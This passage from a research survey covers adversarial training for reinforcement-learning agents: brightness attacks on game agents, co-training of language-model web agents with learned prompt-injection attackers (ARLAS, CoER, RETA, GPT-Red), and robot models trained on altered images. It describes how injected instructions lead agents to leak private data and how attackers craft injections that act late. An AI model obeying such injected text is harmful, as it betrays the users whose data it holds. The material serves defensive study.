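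The evidence against adversarial training comes from a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness, the adversarially trained agent's performance collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent was barely affected. Ordinary agents also did better over a wide range of contrast, rotation and compression settings. Korkmaz proposes that adversarial perturbations mostly alter fine detail, and that training against them leaves agents more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness. SA-DQN's resistance to blur fits this explanation, since blur removes fine detail, but RADIAL's failure does not.

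These changes lie far outside the budget, so the robustness claims for SA-DQN and RADIAL don't cover them. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the SA-DQN agents trained against changes of one grey level, and the brightness shifts were 3 to 20 times that size. Shifting the image by one pixel can change a pixel at the edge of the ball or paddle by 100 levels or more.

Korkmaz anticipates part of this reply by arguing that the budget is a poor measure of what people notice. By a measure based on the internal activity of image-recognition networks, a slight change of perspective in Pong was far less visible than a gradient-based attack (0.014 compared with 0.61). The reply also explains only why adversarial training gave no protection. Ordinary agents coped with brighter images without having trained on them either, so adversarial training seems to have made these agents worse at handling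 them.

It is unclear how general this weakness is. Korkmaz reports ten independent runs but doesn't specify whether these were ten trained agents or ten episodes. If only a few agents were tested, the difference could come from those agents rather than from the method. Training with larger budgets might also remove part of the weakness. Wu and Vorobeychik's best Pong agents withstood every attack tried at a budget of 25/255, which allows any uniform brightness shift of up to 25 levels. If their robustness is real, these agents should pass Korkmaz's brightness test, though not necessarily the tests with rotated or shifted images.

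Korkmaz's later papers mostly restate the finding. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites it as evidence that certified adversarial training limits generalisation. Korkmaz's short summary in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* repeats the brightness results and adds earlier ones on transferred attacks. Perturbations computed on an ordinary agent reduced the performance of SA-DQN agents by 100% on Pong, 76% on BankHeist and 40% on RoadRunner, while random noise reduced it by 6% at most. The summary doesn't give the size of these perturbations. They must have exceeded 1/255 if the Pong agent was like the original SA-DQN one, whose every action was certified against perturbations up to that size. No other group appears to have repeated the brightness experiment or published a direct answer to it in 2025 or 2026.

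## Language-model agents and robot models trained on falsified inputs

The game-playing and walking agents each learned a single task, usually from scratch, whereas a language-model agent starts from a large model that can already write, reason and use software. Like other agents, it works in steps. At each step it reads a web page, an email or a tool's output and chooses an action, such as clicking a button or sending a message. Reinforcement learning can train it further by rewarding completed tasks.

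For a language-model agent, the falsified observation is hostile text. Anyone who can add text to a page the agent will read can plant instructions there, such as an instruction to pass on the user's password. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, receives altered images or sensor readings instead.

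### What replaces ε in text

A small ε keeps changes to an image too slight to notice, but text has no comparable scale. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while adding a thousand words may have no effect. Experiments therefore limit where, how often and how much the attacker can write, and how many attempts it gets.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lets OpenAI's automated attacker edit one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) marks places in the tool results, and the attacker can write once in each. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) allows one injection per task. Attack success depends heavily on the number of attempts, with attackers beating CoER's final agent in 0.25% of cases with one attempt and in 4.97% with up to eight.

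The ISA-MDP assumes that the right next action is the same with or without the injection. This is true if the page still contains everything the task needs, but experiments don't always guarantee that. In Hashmi and colleagues' simulated pages, a button the agent needs can disappear when the injection appears, and nobody checked whether each task was still possible.

### An attacker and an agent that learn together

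Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained two language models against each other, one as a web agent and one as its attacker. In their method, ARLAS, both models first imitate successful episodes played by larger models. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent receives a web task and some invented private data.
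2. At every step, the attacker reads the page and inserts an injection at a random line.
3. The agent reads the altered page and acts.
4. The episode ends when the agent leaks private data, finishes or fails the task, or has used its five steps.
5. The algorithm updates both models.

The agent receives +1 for finishing the task without a leak and −1 for any other outcome, so it gets the same penalty for refusing to work as for leaking. The attacker receives +1 for a leak and −1 otherwise.

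The updates use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic. The agent attempts each task 16 times, and the advantage of each attempt is

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four attempts succeed and twelve fail, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the attacker defeats all sixteen, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

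The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B on tasks it had not trained on. The last two columns give rates under the final attacker.

| Agent | Task success, no attack | Attack success | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 55% | 15% |
| After imitation | 50% | 53% | 22% |
| After reinforcement learning | 56% | 37% | 33% |

Imitation produced most of the gain on clean pages, and reinforcement learning produced nearly all of the drop in attack success. An agent that practised the tasks without an attacker reached 59% on clean pages, so training with attacks at every step lowered that score by about three points at most. The agent trained under constant attack still learned, though it was already competent when the attacks began.

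ARLAS trains the agent against attackers chosen at random from all earlier ones, to avoid the cycling that can occur between two learners in control tasks. In a separate comparison, the final attacker succeeded 34% of the time against this agent and 41% of the time against one trained against only the latest attacker.

The benefit did not carry over well to other settings. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks and attacks, the attack success rate fell only from 6.3% to 5.4%. With another starting model, Qwen3 14B, the final attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the original agent and 17% (standard error 2 points) against the trained one.

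### Rewards that make refusal a bad bargain

An agent that refuses every task resists every attack, much as a game agent can become robust by ignoring the screen. CoER's reward for the agent is 1 for finishing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 for carrying out the attacker's goal, whether or not it also finishes the task. If S is the chance of safe completion and C the chance of compromise, the average reward is

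1.2 · S − 0.8 · C − 0.2.

An agent that refuses everything scores −0.2, and attempting the task scores higher on average whenever S is more than two thirds of C. In testing, even the untrained agent, with S = 39.6% and C = 41.3%, averaged about −0.06, which is better than refusing everything.

*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) scores safety and progress separately at each step. The agent receives +2 for refusing an injection and −8 for obeying it, plus +1.2 for advancing the task or −2.5 for wasting the step. An agent that refuses and then stalls gets −0.5 in total, while one that refuses and carries on gets 3.2.

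The heavy penalty for obeying has less effect than its size suggests, because the algorithm standardises each score across several attempts at the same prompt. If three attempts refuse and one obeys, each refusal gets a safety advantage of +0.58 and the attempt that obeys gets −1.73, whether the penalty is 8 or 2. Yang and colleagues also reserve a quarter of the training prompts for clean pages. They report that the attack success rate fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, and that the agent finished 83.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 60.2% for the best alternative.

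In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) base the reward on a judge that compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one alone. They expect this to make the reward harder to exploit.

An attack success rate means little without the task success rate. In the CoER tests, only 2.4% of adaptive attacks succeeded against a model that an earlier project had trained to resist harmful chat requests, but that model completed only 7.6% of tasks without an attack. It was trained from a different starting model, so its low completion rate may reflect poor tool use rather than excessive caution.

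### Where CoER's robustness came from

CoER trains Qwen3.5-9B in three stages. First, the attacker learns to imitate successful attacks. The attacker and agent then train together with PPO, each against current and past versions of the other. In the last stage, two stronger models perform the tasks under attack, and the agent learns to copy 5,760 of their safe, successful episodes.

In the second stage, three quarters of the 12,705 training tasks include an attack. Some of the attacked episodes train only the attacker, so about 69% of the episodes the agent learns from include an attack.

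| Agent | Task success, no attack | Attack success | Safe completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| PPO against fixed attacks | 75.6% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, latest opponent only | 80.0% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training, current and past opponents | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then copying stronger models | 80.5% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

After reinforcement learning alone, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The rest of the improvement came from copying models that were already robust, with attack success rates of 0.4% and 5.1%. When the original agent skipped co-training and copied episodes recorded under fixed attacks, attack success fell to 15.0%, lower than co-training achieved. Co-training still helped, since attack success after copying the final set of episodes was 0.25% for an agent that had been co-trained and 6.0% for one that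 had not.

Attacks from a different source succeeded more often. On the AgentLAB benchmark, where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, attack success fell from 37.4% to 15.8% after co-training and only to 14.1% after copying. The attackers in the main test came from CoER's own training and shared the agent's base model, so the 0.2% success rate there is probably low partly because the agent was familiar with them. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also resumed training an attacker against the finished agent, and its success peaked at 0.59%, but that attacker belonged to the same family. All the figures for the finished agent come from one training run.

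### Attackers that run out of ideas

A learning attacker tends to find a trick that works and repeat it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot experiment in which attacks generated by reinforcement learning clustered around two templates. The researchers then trained an agent to imitate safe responses to these attacks. The average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The share of tasks the agent completed on clean inputs also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

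Two changes helped. Training the agent to also reason about whether each action followed from the user's request reduced the average success of the unfamiliar attacks to 4.2% and brought clean task success back up to 54.6%. The other change was to have a language model describe the strategy behind each attack, and an algorithm try to rebuild that description from a small dictionary of known strategies. The attacker receives a higher reward when the rebuilt description is a poor match.

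For each 50-step phase, He, Wang and colleagues trained a new agent on that phase's attacks and tested it on an unfamiliar family of attacks. Without the variety reward, attack success rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. Both runs ended at similar levels, so the main evidence for the reward is the direction of change. Their full method, RETA, kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%.

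Wallace and colleagues encountered the same problem at a much larger scale. Attackers trained against a single agent often collapsed onto a narrow set of strategies. Training an attacker against many agents with different weaknesses encouraged probing of each one, and attacks that succeeded on one agent often failed on others.

Defences can overfit even when the attacker's goal stays the same. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 standard attacks so that the hostile request blended into the task and took effect several steps later. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against one trained defence and from 8% to 54% against a separate monitoring model. Their own attacker therefore searches for injections that succeed often and take effect late. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also broadens the attacks, using an attacker that constructs whole tasks to expose unsafe tool use.

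### Training commercial agents

OpenAI trains its commercial models in a similar way. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in the company's browser agent. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it keeps training new versions of the agent against this attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently work.

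GPT-Red, an attacker that extends this approach, earns a reward during training for a valid attack that succeeds, while the agents earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack on the agent before submitting one. OpenAI then used the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks in the ordinary reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6 and held back the stronger half for testing.

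In a repeat of a public attack competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used text imitating the model's own reasoning, a difficult type of attack, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. These figures also don't measure how many legitimate tasks the model finished.

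Anthropic likewise places injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply. It reported a 1% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser and still called this a meaningful risk. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the true success rate were 2.3%, 129 independent trials would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

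### Clean practice first, or attacks at once

Adversarial training of a language-model agent always starts after pretraining, but it can start at different points in the reinforcement learning that follows. Hashmi and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of this timing.

The 4-billion-parameter web agent trains inside a world model, a second language model that predicts the page that follows each action. The first stage has three rounds and no attacks. A third model writes the tasks and gets the highest reward when the agent solves about half of them. In the second stage, which also has three rounds, an attacker trains alongside the agent, and the agent practises on clean tasks, new attacks and attacks from earlier rounds. The algorithm replays a run in which the agent succeeded, inserts the attacker's injection partway through and rewards the attacker only if the agent now fails,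 so the attacker gets no reward for tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

A second version skips the first stage and trains under attack from the start. Each cell shows task success without an attack, followed by average task success under three learned attackers.

| Version | Before the attacks | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stage first | 79.3% / 54.3% | 77.3% / 53.7% | 78.0% / 56.4% | 81.3% / 57.5% |
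| Attacks at once | 74.9% / 48.1% | 71.6% / 52.8% | 76.0% / 57.0% | 76.7% / 57.0% |

Both versions lost some clean performance in the first round of attacks and then recovered it. The version that skipped the clean stage scored 4.7 points lower on clean tasks and 0.4 points lower under attack, though the 0.4-point difference is too small to be meaningful. The version with a clean stage had twice as many rounds of training, so the extra training, rather than the order of the stages, may explain its advantage on clean tasks. The three test attackers also came from that version's training, so they were more familiar to it than to the other version.

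Clean practice also made the agent more resistant to attack. Two thirds of the first version's total gain under attack, from 48.1% to 54.3%, came before its training included any injections. Against Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that took no part in training, task success rose from 23.0% for the original agent to 30.7% for the final one.

These scores come from a language model that judges simulated pages, and it sometimes accepts wrong answers. In a real browser with a strict check, the clean stage raised task success from 25.6% to 44.4%. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the attack-trained agents in that setting.

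### Robot models and altered images

For vision-language-action models, ε could keep its old meaning because the input is again an image, but *RobustVLA* (2025) uses broader changes. It continues training a pretrained robot model by reinforcement learning while the camera image is shifted, rotated, recoloured, partly covered or partly erased. In separate tests that added random noise to the robot's actions, the method did better than every alternative at standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

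No adversary chooses these changes to exploit the model's weaknesses, so the results are more relevant to bad lighting or a knocked camera than to deliberate attack. They don't show whether worst-case images would make this kind of training unstable.

Protecting one of a robot model's inputs may also make the model more vulnerable to attacks on another. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes work on multi-sensor perception systems in which adversarial training on one sensor's data could weaken the system against attacks on the others. The proposed remedy was to train on attacks against all the sensors. That work did not involve reinforcement learning, but it gives a reason to test a robot hardened against altered images with false readings from its other sensors too.
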